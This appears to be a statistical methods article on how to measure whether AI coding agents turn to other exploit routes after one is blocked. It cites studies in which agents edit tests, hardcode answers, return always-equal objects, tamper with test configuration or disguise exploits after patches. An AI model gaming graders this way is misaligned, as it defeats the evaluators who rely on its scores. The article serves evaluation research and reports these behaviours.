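# Sample sizes and statistics for detecting rare rerouting by AI agents

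## What a rerouting experiment measures, and why low rates make it hard

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading a code repository, editing files and running tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a coding agent as a model plus a harness. The model takes in and returns text. The harness is ordinary code that runs the commands the model outputs and feeds back the results. A rollout is one complete run of an agent on one task.

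Developers train and test such agents on tasks that a program can grade, but the grader doesn't check everything the developers care about. An agent can therefore sometimes get credit without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the tests or reading a leaked answer. This is called an exploit, or reward hacking, and each defined way of doing it is called a route.

When evaluators find a route, they usually close it, which can help a good deal. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. But evaluators can't tell from a lower total what happened in the rollouts that would have used the closed route. The agent may do the work honestly, fail, or cheat another way. If it mostly cheats another way, the scores are hardly more trustworthy than before, and the problem is mainly the agent's general readiness to take unearned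 credit rather than the one route.

A blocking experiment is meant to tell these cases apart. Blocking means making a route unusable while leaving the task and the other routes unchanged. The evaluators run the agent many times with the route available (the open arm) and many times with it blocked (the blocked arm), then compare how often it uses other routes. Rerouting means using another route because the one the agent would have used is blocked, so the experiment needs both arms to test whether the block caused the change.

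Gui's own study ran nine models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, all in a sandbox with no network and no trace of the later fix in the repository's history. Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway, and when one place turned up nothing, many moved on to less ordinary ones. These later searches may be rerouting, but the study had no open arm, so we can't tell how many of them the agents would have made with the first route open.

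### Blocking while training continues

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), report a blocking experiment with a very large effect. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, on programming-contest problems by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three gaps, each open to a different family of exploits. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit early in a way that passes for success, or tamper with the test configuration. They checked whether solutions worked with a complete suite that did not affect the reward. They counted a solution as a hack if it did well on the flawed suite but failed the complete one.

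After about 180 training steps, the model hacked at a rate of about 0.40 and was still climbing. The researchers then copied the model and kept training the copies under different rewards, without telling the model that anything had changed. In each of three copies, they patched two of the three gaps and left a different one open. Sixty steps later, the rate of hacks through the open gap was 0.61 for the equality trick, 0.54 for the test configuration and 0.49 for the early exit. In each copy, these hacks made up 85 to 91% of all hacks.

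Dividing one set of figures by the other gives a total hack rate between 0.54 and 0.72 in these copies. With no loopholes closed, the rate levels off near 0.65. So once the model had sixty more steps to adjust, closing two of the three loopholes seems to have changed how often it hacked only a little, but greatly changed how it did so.

Beigi and colleagues give these rates without confidence intervals or rollout counts, but this hardly affects the main finding. At the moment of copying, the three families had a combined rate of about 0.40, or roughly 0.13 each on average. Sixty steps later, the open family averaged 0.55. Even if each figure came from only 100 rollouts, chance would typically move it by about 0.05, so a rise of about 0.4 is clear without a significance test.

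Most evaluators should not expect a jump like that, because training continued after the block. Every hack through the remaining gap earned reward, which made the next one more likely, so sixty steps can turn a weak tendency into the model's main habit. Training also changed behaviour quickly in other copies. When the researchers switched the reward to the complete suite, the hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps. When they restored the flawed suite after 80 steps with the complete one, the hack rate returned to 0.25 in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

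Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built the same kind of pressure into simulated regulations. After each round of training, they patched the loopholes the model had exploited, and the model then found subtler ones.

An evaluator who tests a finished agent has no such amplifier, because the agent's weights stay the same from one rollout to the next. The block can only bring out a tendency the agent already has, so if that tendency is weak, the rise in rerouting will be small.

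### Rates of a few percent

The exploit rates in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) give a sense of how low the starting rate in a rerouting experiment can be. Desai and colleagues audited 1,300 rollouts on a benchmark of 20 software tasks with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. They did not block routes one at a time, so the study does not measure rerouting. With the help of a language-model judge, they counted a rollout as an exploit if the agent submitted work containing a deliberate bypass of the grader. The grader's defences caught all 132 exploits, so none earned credit. GPT-5.5 submitted such a bypass in 52 of 200 rollouts (26%), and Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 200 (0.5%). Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the audit can miss an exploit that leaves no trace in the record.

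These models date from mid-2026, and newer ones still attempt reward hacking. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) applied similar scoring tiers to 3,000 rollouts of ten model configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and reports attempted reward hacking in every configuration. The study ran each task only three times per reasoning setting and lists the resulting wide confidence intervals as a limitation.

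In SWE-Marathon, GLM-5.1 had 2 exploits in 100 rollouts, a count between the two extremes. Suppose an evaluator sees the same count in an open arm, where 2 of 100 rollouts use some route other than the one under study. The evaluator then blocks that route, runs another 100 rollouts, and finds 4 that use another route. The evaluator must now decide whether this doubling of the rate shows that the agent rerouted.

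### What chance does to 2 in 100

The usual starting point is the binomial model. It treats each rollout as a toss of the same biased coin, which comes up "exploit" with a fixed probability $p$, independently of the other tosses. The probability of exactly $k$ exploits in $n$ rollouts is then

$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The independence assumption does not fully hold for real rollouts, because attempts at the same task tend to be similar. The true uncertainty is therefore usually larger than the figures below.

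An agent whose true rate is exactly 2% will show no exploits in 13% of 100-rollout batches, one exploit in 27%, two in 27%, three in 18%, and four or more in 14%. So a count of 4 can easily come from an agent whose true rate is still 2%. Conversely, an agent whose true rate is 4% will show two or fewer exploits in 23% of batches.

The standard error summarizes this spread as the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Under the binomial model it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the formula Desai and colleagues use for their error bars. It is 1.4 percentage points for 2 in 100 and 2.0 points for 4 in 100. Squaring these two errors, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.4 points for the difference between the arms. The measured rise of 2 points is smaller than that standard error.

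Low rates have smaller standard errors in absolute terms but larger ones relative to the rate. GPT-5.5's 26% has a standard error of 3.1 points, more than twice the error on 2 in 100. For rare events, the relative error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of exploits seen, almost regardless of the number of rollouts. The standard error is about 12% of the rate for GPT-5.5's 52 exploits and about 70% for 2 exploits, so a doubling is much harder to detect in the second case. Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of exploits, and at a rate of 2% it takes an average of 50 rollouts to get one.

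### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, over many repeats of an experiment, would contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The textbook 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 2 exploits in 100 rollouts, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, though an exploit rate can't be negative. The result is worse for 0 in 100, because the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%, which would mean that 100 clean rollouts prove the agent never cheats.

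The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, avoids this by using the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the true rate that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate that would produce a count at least as low 2.5% of the time. For 2 in 100 the interval runs from 0.24% to 7.0%, and for 4 in 100 from 1.1% to 9.9%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

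Desai and colleagues' exploit counts, with the exact intervals that follow from them if the rollouts are independent, look like this:

| Model | Rollouts | Exploits | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 52 | 26.0% | 20.1% to 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 44 | 22.0% | 16.5% to 28.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 12 | 12.0% | 6.4% to 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 9 | 9.0% | 4.2% to 16.4% |
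| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 2.8% to 9.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 0 | 0.0% | 0% to 3.6% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is clearly real, but the order of the last four could be due to chance. An experiment that blocked a route for one of those four models would start from a poorly known baseline rate. Clean records elsewhere leave similar uncertainty. Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 three times on each of the 20 tasks and found nothing that looked like cheating except some package searches on one task, which Gui reads as ordinary engineering. Zero cases in 60 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

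In a rerouting experiment, the relevant confidence interval is for the difference between the arms. With rates of 2 in 100 and 4 in 100, the approximate 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 6.7. The data are therefore compatible with a block that made other exploits rarer, had no effect on them, or more than tripled their rate.

### p-values, false positives and power

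The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the block had no effect. Fisher's exact test, a common way to compute it for small counts, fixes the total at six exploits in 200 rollouts and calculates the probability of each possible split between the two arms. Four or more of the six would land in the blocked arm by chance 34% of the time. If gaps at least as large in the opposite direction also count as extreme, the p-value is 0.68.

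By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. This threshold limits false positives. If the block has no effect, the test should wrongly detect one in at most 5% of experiments. With 2 exploits in the open arm, 4 in the blocked arm is far from significant, since the blocked arm would need 10 before the two-sided p-value fell below 0.05.

The p-value of 0.68 is calculated by assuming that the block did nothing, so it does not mean there is a 68% chance that the block did nothing. It is more direct to compare how probable the data are under each explanation. Counts of 2 and 4 are about 1.4 times as probable if the true rates are 2% and 4% as they are if both rates are 3%. This is only slight evidence for a rise, and one exploit more or less in either arm would noticeably change the ratio.

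So the evaluator cannot claim that the agent rerouted. Whether the evaluator can claim that it did not depends on the experiment's power, which is the probability that the test detects a rise of a stated size when the rise is real. Suppose blocking the route doubles the use of other routes, from 2% to 4%. With 100 rollouts in each arm and the two-sided exact test, the power is about 4%, so the experiment would miss a true doubling about 96 times in 100. Power can fall below the 5% significance threshold because the exact test is very conservative with counts this small. If both true rates are 2%, only about 0.5% of experiments give false positives. A one-sided test, which counts only rises as extreme, increases the power to about 8%, which is still far too low.

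A non-significant result from such an experiment therefore gives almost no information about whether the block doubles the rate. It occurs about 96% of the time if the block doubles the rate and more than 99% of the time if the block has no effect. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and then learned only that the test found no significant rise, should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 49%.

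## Choosing which rate to compare

An evaluator who finds 2 exploits in the open arm and 4 in the blocked arm needs to know what rise to expect from an ordinary agent. If half of the open-arm rollouts used the route that the evaluator then closed, the block makes about half of all rollouts go another way, and a few of those will cheat by another route, as a few rollouts always do. The exploit rate could then double even if the agent has no special drive to get around the block. The evaluator should therefore choose which rate to compare, and what value to compare it with, before calculating how many rollouts to run.

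We call the blocked route A and all other routes together B. The share of open-arm rollouts that use A is $a_0$. The alternative-exploit rates $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the shares of rollouts that use B in the open arm and the blocked arm, respectively. To keep the formulas simple, we first assume that the block stops A completely and that no rollout uses both A and B.

### Three candidate measures

The total exploit rate is $a_0 + b_0$ in the open arm and $b_1$ in the blocked arm. It is the right measure for deciding how far to trust the scores, since a false pass inflates them equally whichever route produced it. But it measures rerouting poorly, because the drop from closing A is usually much larger than any rise in B.

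The alternative-exploit rate excludes A, so the comparison is between $b_1$ and $b_0$. If the two arms differ only in the block, $b_1 - b_0$ estimates the block's effect on the use of other routes. This comparison needs fewer assumptions than any other measure of rerouting.

An evaluator may also want to know what share of the stopped agents reroute, where a stopped agent is one that would have used A if A had been open. Nobody can pick these agents out with certainty, because each rollout happens in only one arm, but their average behaviour follows from the rates. In the blocked arm, the rollouts that would never have used A still contribute $b_0$ to the rate of B. The stopped agents make up a share $a_0$ of all rollouts, and if a fraction $d$ of them turn to B, they add $a_0 d$. So $b_1 = b_0 + a_0 d$, and

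$$d = \frac{b_1 - b_0}{a_0}.$$

This is the displaced share. Here is how the three measures behave when half of the open-arm rollouts use A and 2% use B:

| Alternative rate after blocking | Change in total rate | Change in alternative rate | Displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −50 points | 0 points | 0% |
| 4% | −48 points | +2 points | 4% |
| 12% | −40 points | +10 points | 20% |
| 52% | 0 points | +50 points | 100% |

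In the 12% row, the total rate falls by more than three quarters, yet one in five of the stopped agents goes on to cheat another way. Beigi and colleagues kept training a coding model after closing two loopholes, and its results were close to those in the bottom row.

Economists use the same formula for shoppers. In *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, Conlon and Mortimer (2021) define a diversion ratio as the fraction who switch to a given substitute among consumers who leave a product after its price rises. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) applies the idea to an experiment in which people choose a book and then make a second choice. The predicted diversion from book $j$ to book $k$ is the increase in $k$'s share of choices after $j$ disappears, divided by $j$'s original share.

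Conlon and Mortimer also show that the ratio depends on what makes people leave, because a price change, a quality change and a removal from the shelf each move a different mix of buyers. The same should hold for agents. A warning mostly turns away agents that were only mildly inclined to use A, while a technical block stops all of them, so the displaced share measured under one intervention may not apply to another.

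### When the displaced share can be trusted

The derivation assumes that the block affects only the rollouts that would have used A. That fails if agents in other rollouts take the block as a warning and use B less, which makes the estimated displaced share too low and can even make it negative. A visible block can also suggest to agents that the grader is worth attacking, which pushes the estimate up. The derivation also assumes that B stays as available as before. If the evaluator stops test edits by making a whole directory read-only, and a second exploit needs to write to that directory, the block has closed part of B as well.

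Dividing by $a_0$ also magnifies the noise. Comparing 2 in 100 with 4 in 100 gave an interval of −2.7 to +6.7 points. If half of the open-arm rollouts used A, the interval for the displaced share is about −5% to 13%. If only 5% used A, it is −54% to 134%, which includes every possible share from 0% to 100%. Even if every stopped agent rerouted, the alternative rate could also rise by no more than $a_0$, so a rarely used route is a bad one to block in this kind of experiment.

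### The redistribution baseline

Any rise in B that the block causes is rerouting, but a small rise may be weak evidence about the agent. The redistribution baseline is the rate of B to expect if blocked agents then behave like agents that never tried A.

In the open arm, a share $1 - a_0$ of rollouts leave A alone, and $b_0$ of all rollouts are in that group and use B. Within the group, B therefore occurs at a rate of $b_0/(1 - a_0)$. If the stopped agents use B at this rate too, then so does the whole blocked arm:

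$$b_1^{\text{baseline}} = b_0 + a_0\,\frac{b_0}{1 - a_0} = \frac{b_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

With $b_0 = 2\%$, the baseline is 4% if $a_0 = 50\%$ and 2.5% if $a_0 = 20\%$. So 4 exploits in 100 rollouts would match the expected number in the first case and be somewhat above it in the second, although 100 rollouts can't distinguish 2.5% from 4%. The displaced share at the baseline is also $b_0/(1-a_0)$. In the first case, this means 4% of the stopped agents reroute, the same as the rate of B among agents that did not use A.

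A plain logit model of choice gives the same expression. Each option has a fixed weight, so removing one leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (2022), slides from a US Federal Trade Commission economics conference, gives the diversion to a substitute in this model as the substitute's share divided by one minus the removed product's share. An agent's options include honest work and giving up, so most stopped agents would choose one of those.

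The slides also cover mixed logit models, in which people have different weights. The formula then holds for each person but generally not for the pooled shares. Differences between tasks cause the same problem for agents. Suppose that on half of the tasks 90% of open-arm rollouts use A and 1% use B, while on the other half 10% use A and 3% use B. The pooled rates are 50% and 2%, which gives a baseline of 4%. Calculated separately for each half, the baselines are 10% and 3.3%, which average 6.7%. If the rates of B in the two halves were instead 0.2% and 3.8%, the pooled rates would be the same, but the average baseline would be 3.1%.

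It is therefore better to calculate the baseline for each task and then average. But with five or ten rollouts per task, the per-task baselines are very noisy, and a task on which every open-arm rollout uses A has no baseline. Grouping tasks by how often agents use A on them is a reasonable compromise, provided the evaluator forms the groups from data other than the results being tested.

If $b_1$ is clearly above a baseline calculated this way, stopped agents are more inclined to use B than agents that never tried A. Being stopped may have made them search harder for another way. But agents that try A may also have been willing to use any available cheat from the start, for instance because they had already decided that they couldn't solve the task honestly. The rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the second requires only a general willingness to cheat, not persistence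 after being stopped.

A result at or below the baseline does not prove that the willingness is gone, either. When Beigi and colleagues switched their model to a sound reward, it hacked far less, but direct questions still drew out its knowledge of what the flawed tests would accept. A stopped agent may also have less opportunity to reroute than one that never tried A, because it has already used part of its time. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of exploits in agent benchmarks, found that agents typically exploit in the middle of a run, after legitimate work.

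### Rollouts that use more than one route

In the examples so far, no rollout uses both A and B, but some real rollouts do. *BenchShield* found reward hacking in 314 of 456 rollouts, and 80 of those 314 contained more than one independent exploit, though the exploits did not necessarily use different routes.

Let $c_0$ be the share of open-arm rollouts that use both A and B. Only $b_0 - c_0$ of all rollouts now use B and leave A alone, so the baseline becomes

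$$\frac{b_0 - c_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

If using one route makes the other neither more nor less likely, then $c_0 = a_0 b_0$ and the baseline is $b_0$. In the example with rates of 50% and 2%, the expected rate after blocking is 2%, compared with 4% when the routes never occur together. The simple formula gives a higher rate only because it assumes that agents skip B once they have A. When some agents use both routes, the displaced share is the share of stopped agents that use B under the block, minus the share of them that would have used B anyway.

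The alternative-exploit rate includes every rollout that uses B, whether or not it also uses A. If the evaluator counted only rollouts that use B but not A, closing A would raise the count even if the agent used B no more often, because rollouts that would have used both exploits would now use only B.

These calculations depend on how the evaluator distinguishes one route from another. Liu and colleagues found that after a patch, their model's later outputs often kept the same exploit mechanism and only looked more compliant with the patch's wording. Such an output counts as rerouting if routes are defined by wording, but as a failure of the block on A if they are defined by mechanism. Defining routes by mechanism is usually more useful, since a proper fix would have stopped the output.

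### Attempts and successes

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count trying a route as using it. Fu and colleagues distinguish three levels, using a suspicion score from 0 to 1. An attempt scores at least 0.3, a level that includes probing for solution files and other actions that mostly didn't affect the outcome. An exploit scores at least 0.85 and typically involves a strategy meant to pass the checks without making the intended repair. A successful exploit must also earn the award.

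The integrity of the scores depends on successes, but a working block on A prevents any success through A, so successes there can't show what the agent tried to do. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) placed a gate in front of a service that coding agents used. The gate stopped every forbidden request, so only the logged attempts were informative. Attempts are also the better measure of rerouting to B, because an agent that turns to B and fails has still rerouted.

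Attempts are more common than successes, which makes their rates easier to estimate, but a low threshold for what counts as an attempt will include ordinary curiosity. Some attempts also had no chance of working. In *BenchShield*, roughly half of one set of annotators' notes described attempts that relied on a workspace feature that the grader ignored. Such an attempt is evidence about the agent's intentions but doesn't affect its score. Successes can be hard to count, too. The benchmarks' records showed a link to the reward for almost none of the attempts, so evaluators who want to count successes should set up the logging before the experiment starts.

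The evaluator has to use the same level for $a_0$, $b_0$ and $b_1$. An evaluator who counts successes in the open arm and attempts in the blocked arm can measure a large rise even if the agent behaves identically in both.

### Looking only at the rollouts that met the block

If we take only the blocked-arm rollouts that ran into the block and compare the share of them that then used B with $b_0$, we can find a large effect where there is none, even though this comparison seems to measure the stopped agents directly.

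Suppose each arm has 1,000 rollouts, 200 on tasks with faulty tests and 800 on sound tasks. On the faulty tasks, agents try A half the time and use B 10% of the time, independently of each other. On the sound tasks, the rates are 1% and 0.5%. Suppose also that blocking A doesn't change how often agents use B. Both arms then have about 24 rollouts that use B, or 2.4%. In the blocked arm, 108 rollouts try A and are blocked, 100 of them on faulty tasks. About 10 of the 108 use B, or 9.3%, which is nearly four times the open-arm rate. The difference arises only because agents are more likely both to try A and to use B on the faulty tasks.

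Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the experiment's intervention could have affected. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their estimates by dropping or selecting cases in this way. Coppock (2019) describes an experiment that sent election officials emails under Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of those with non-Latino white names, a sound comparison because it included every email sent. A secondary analysis compared how friendly the replies were, but the names had already influenced who replied, so the two sets of repliers were no longer alike.

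An evaluator can safely limit the comparison to agents that try A only if the block is invisible until an agent tries it. The arms are then identical up to the first attempt, so the block can't influence which agents make it. Among the rollouts that attempt A, the difference in use of B between the blocked and open arms directly estimates the displaced share. If agents can see the block beforehand, for example because a file is missing, some never make the attempt, and the ones that do are probably more determined.

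Dropping unfinished rollouts can cause the same bias. An agent that looks for a second route tends to run longer and is more likely to hit the time limit, so dropping timeouts also drops some of the rerouting. The denominator should include every rollout that started.

### What these choices do to real counts

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gives an example where the definition changes the answer. The study used nine programming problems with a defective checker or wrong test data, so an agent could write a valid solution and still fail. Eight models tried each problem five times in each condition, giving 360 rollouts per condition (Gomez calls them episodes).

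The baseline condition had no intervention. The other three gave the agent a written policy against reward hacking, a tool for reporting problems to a human, or both. An episode counted as reward hacking if the agent hardcoded answers or changed the test files. A language-model judge looked for hardcoding in the final code, and a comparison of the files before and after the run detected changes to the test files.

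With both the policy and the tool, reward hacking fell from 85 episodes (23.6%) to 19 (5.3%). The judge labeled doubtful solutions "heuristic" if it did not class them as hacking. These rose from 25 episodes (6.9%) to 34 (9.4%), which Gomez reads as a sign of partial displacement. Some of them (8 at baseline and 3 with both interventions) also involved edited test files, so they were already in the hacking count. Excluding them leaves 17 heuristic episodes at baseline and 31 with both interventions. The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test, which treats all episodes as independent.

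| What counts | Baseline | Policy and tool | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any heuristic solution | 25 (6.9%) | 34 (9.4%) | 0.28 |
| Heuristic solutions without test edits | 17 (4.7%) | 31 (8.6%) | 0.051 |
| Reward hacking or heuristic | 102 (28.3%) | 50 (13.9%) | below 0.001 |

The difference in the top row looks like noise. The middle row is borderline, and a chi-square test without the usual correction for small counts would give p = 0.036. But the middle row excludes episodes that also involved hacking, so it has the upward drift described above. The redistribution baseline accounts for that drift. At baseline, 17 of the 275 episodes without hacking (6.2%) were heuristic. With both interventions, 341 episodes involved no hacking, so the same rate predicts about 21 heuristic episodes. The observed count of 31 is higher, but the p-value for the gap is about 0.2. This comparison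 selects on hacking, which the intervention changed, and is legitimate only because the redistribution hypothesis is about the episodes without hacking.

Because hacking did not stop completely, the denominator of the displaced share should be the fall in hacking, which was 66 episodes. The 9 extra heuristic solutions are 14% of that, and the 14 extra without test edits are 21%. The lower figure has a rough 95% interval from −8% to 36%, so the data are compatible with no displacement or with displacement of a third. The drop in the combined total is much clearer and supports Gomez's conclusion that the intervention did more than move episodes from one label to another.

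It is also unclear whether a heuristic solution is an exploit. Gomez describes the category as solutions that the judge can't fully verify but that show no sign of being built around the tests. However, the judge's instructions give recognising test patterns and returning precomputed answers as an example. If most of the 34 were of that kind, they would be a second route. If most were honest guesses at an algorithm, the rise would not mainly be a rise in cheating. Beigi and colleagues also have a middle category, "narrow-honest", for solutions that score at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete ones, and they don't count these as hacks. Judges can also misclassify solutions.

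In the two remaining conditions, agents produced 33 heuristic solutions with the policy alone and 22 with the reporting tool alone. The rise therefore appears only where agents had the policy, which hints at the cause. Pooling the conditions gives 67 in 720 with the policy and 47 in 720 without it, with a p-value of about 0.06. Because this comparison was chosen after seeing the counts, it is weaker evidence than that p-value would normally provide.

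Test-file edits fell from 35 to 15, but their share of all reward hacking rose from 41% to 79% because hardcoding fell faster, from 50 to 4. An evaluator comparing only shares could mistake this for a move from hardcoding to editing. The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts all edits or only those that succeeded. In 30 of the 35 baseline edits, the agent had changed the test file but submitted a solution that independent checks found correct. Edits that got a wrong solution recorded as a pass went from 2 to 3, so an evaluator counting only those would see no improvement in tampering.

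These results don't measure how the agents would respond to a technical block, because the hardcoding and editing routes stayed open throughout. The agents got instructions not to use those routes and a legitimate way out, which they took in 95 of the 360 episodes with both interventions. Agents that find a route closed and have nobody to report it to could behave quite differently. The tests above also ignore the grouping of episodes by problem. Baseline hacking ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another, and Gomez found that episodes on the same problem were strongly correlated, so the evidence for displacement is probably weaker than the p-values indicate.

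Gomez fixed the definition of reward hacking before the analysis but reported the displacement figures among the additional results. An experiment about rerouting should also fix its definition of an alternative exploit before the analysis. For most such experiments, the best main comparison is $b_1$ against $b_0$, counting attempts and including rollouts that use both routes. Supporting a claim of special persistence requires a rate above the redistribution baseline, calculated from the open arm. Changing any of these choices can change what the rate measures. For that reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, avoided comparing figures across papers whose protocols measured different quantities.

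## Errors in deciding what counts as an exploit

Even with a fixed definition of an exploit, evaluators will mislabel some of the hundreds or thousands of rollouts they apply it to. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rollouts use an alternative route, and that evaluators flag all 20 but also flag 1% of the other 980. That adds about 10 false alarms, which make up about a third of the flagged rollouts.

### Rules, model judges and human reviewers

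The simplest labelling method is to have a program apply fixed rules to the logs. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses this method, and one of its rules flags any run that reads a folder of grader metadata. Fixed rules are inexpensive to run and apply the same criteria to both arms, but they detect only exploits that somebody anticipated. This is a particular weakness here because a blocked agent may take a route that no rule covers.

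A model judge is a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent cheated. It can recognise unfamiliar exploits, but its reliability varies a lot. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward-hacking benchmark, a GPT-5 judge produced one false positive and no known misses on unambiguous programming-contest problems. The paper warns that larger codebases are probably harder to judge. In *BenchShield*, a model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time. A system that also used records from the evaluation infrastructure was right in 96% of the runs on which it gave a verdict.

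Even 96% accuracy may be too low for rare exploits. If 2% of runs are exploits, a judge that never flags anything is 98% accurate. How often the judge flags honest runs matters more than its accuracy. On tasks with an open exploit, BenchShield's system flagged 3 of the 40 honest runs on which it reached a decision, or 7.5%.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, either. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. Human reviewers then labelled a set of runs chosen to be hard. The judges agreed on 23 of these, and the human label matched theirs in only 18. Because the runs were chosen to be hard, they can't give the error rate over all runs, but the result suggests that two models can make the same mistake.

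Evaluators usually treat human labels as the truth, but people make mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Against expert labels, a majority vote of three reviewers beat a single reviewer by about 3 points on F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that calibration against fallible reviewers measures a judge's agreement with them, which may differ from its accuracy.

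### What the errors do to the measured rates

Two numbers describe a labelling method. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of real exploits that it flags. Its specificity is the share of non-exploits that it leaves unflagged, and the false-positive rate $f$ is one minus the specificity. If $b$ is the true alternative-exploit rate, the observed rate is

$$b^{\text{obs}} = s\,b + f\,(1-b).$$

With 90% sensitivity and 1% false positives, a true rate of 2% appears as 2.8%, and a true rate of 4% appears as 4.6%. The gap between the arms shrinks from 2 points to 1.78, a factor of $s - f$ (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate), and the false positives add noise to both arms. For 80% power at a two-sided 5% threshold, the standard sample-size formula gives about 1,140 rollouts per arm with perfect labels and about 1,750 with these errors.

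False positives increase the required sample size more than missed exploits do. An experiment would need about 1,270 rollouts per arm if the judge missed 10% of exploits but had no false positives, and about 1,520 if it missed none but had a 1% false-positive rate. False positives become a bigger problem as exploits get rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true exploit rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

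However, if $s$ and $f$ are the same in both arms, equal true rates still produce equal observed rates. A significance test on the raw labels then gives no more false positives than usual, and the labelling errors only reduce its power.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for $b$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

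$$b = \frac{b^{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}.$$

An observed rate of 2.78% becomes (2.78 − 1)/0.89, or 2%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when $s$ equals $f$, because a flag is then equally likely for exploits and non-exploits. The formula can also give a negative rate when there are few flags.

The evaluators have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from a calibration set, which is a set of rollouts with both human and judge labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the resulting uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. If $n$ rollouts have only judge labels, and the calibration set contains $m_1$ exploits and $m_0$ non-exploits, the variance is approximately

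$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{b^{\text{obs}}(1-b^{\text{obs}})}{n} + b^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-b)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}\right].$$

The last term usually matters most for rare events, so the calibration set needs many honest rollouts. Published intervals often leave out the calibration terms. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four classical intervals. Three treat sensitivity and specificity as known, and the fourth is known to perform poorly.

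Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Their method's interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while an interval from the judge's raw labels almost never did, except at a few true rates. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. It reduced the bias for all six models, but the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

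In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI starts from the judge's rate and subtracts the judge's average error in a random human-labelled sample. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and PPI also did better in their simulations. But Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if exploits are more common in the calibration set than in the experiment. Rogan–Gladen still works in that case as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, so evaluators can fill its calibration set with known exploits from elsewhere.

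The table below applies the formulas to one arm of 1,750 rollouts, with a true rate of 2%, the same 90%/1% judge and 250 human labels. In the first four rows, people label a random sample of 250 rollouts. In the last row, they label all of the roughly 49 flagged rollouts and a random 201 of the others.

| Use of the 250 human labels | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, ignoring the judge | 0.89 points |
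| Rogan–Gladen | 0.90 points |
| PPI | 0.81 points |
| PPI++ | 0.63 points |
| Review every flag, sample the rest | 0.44 points |

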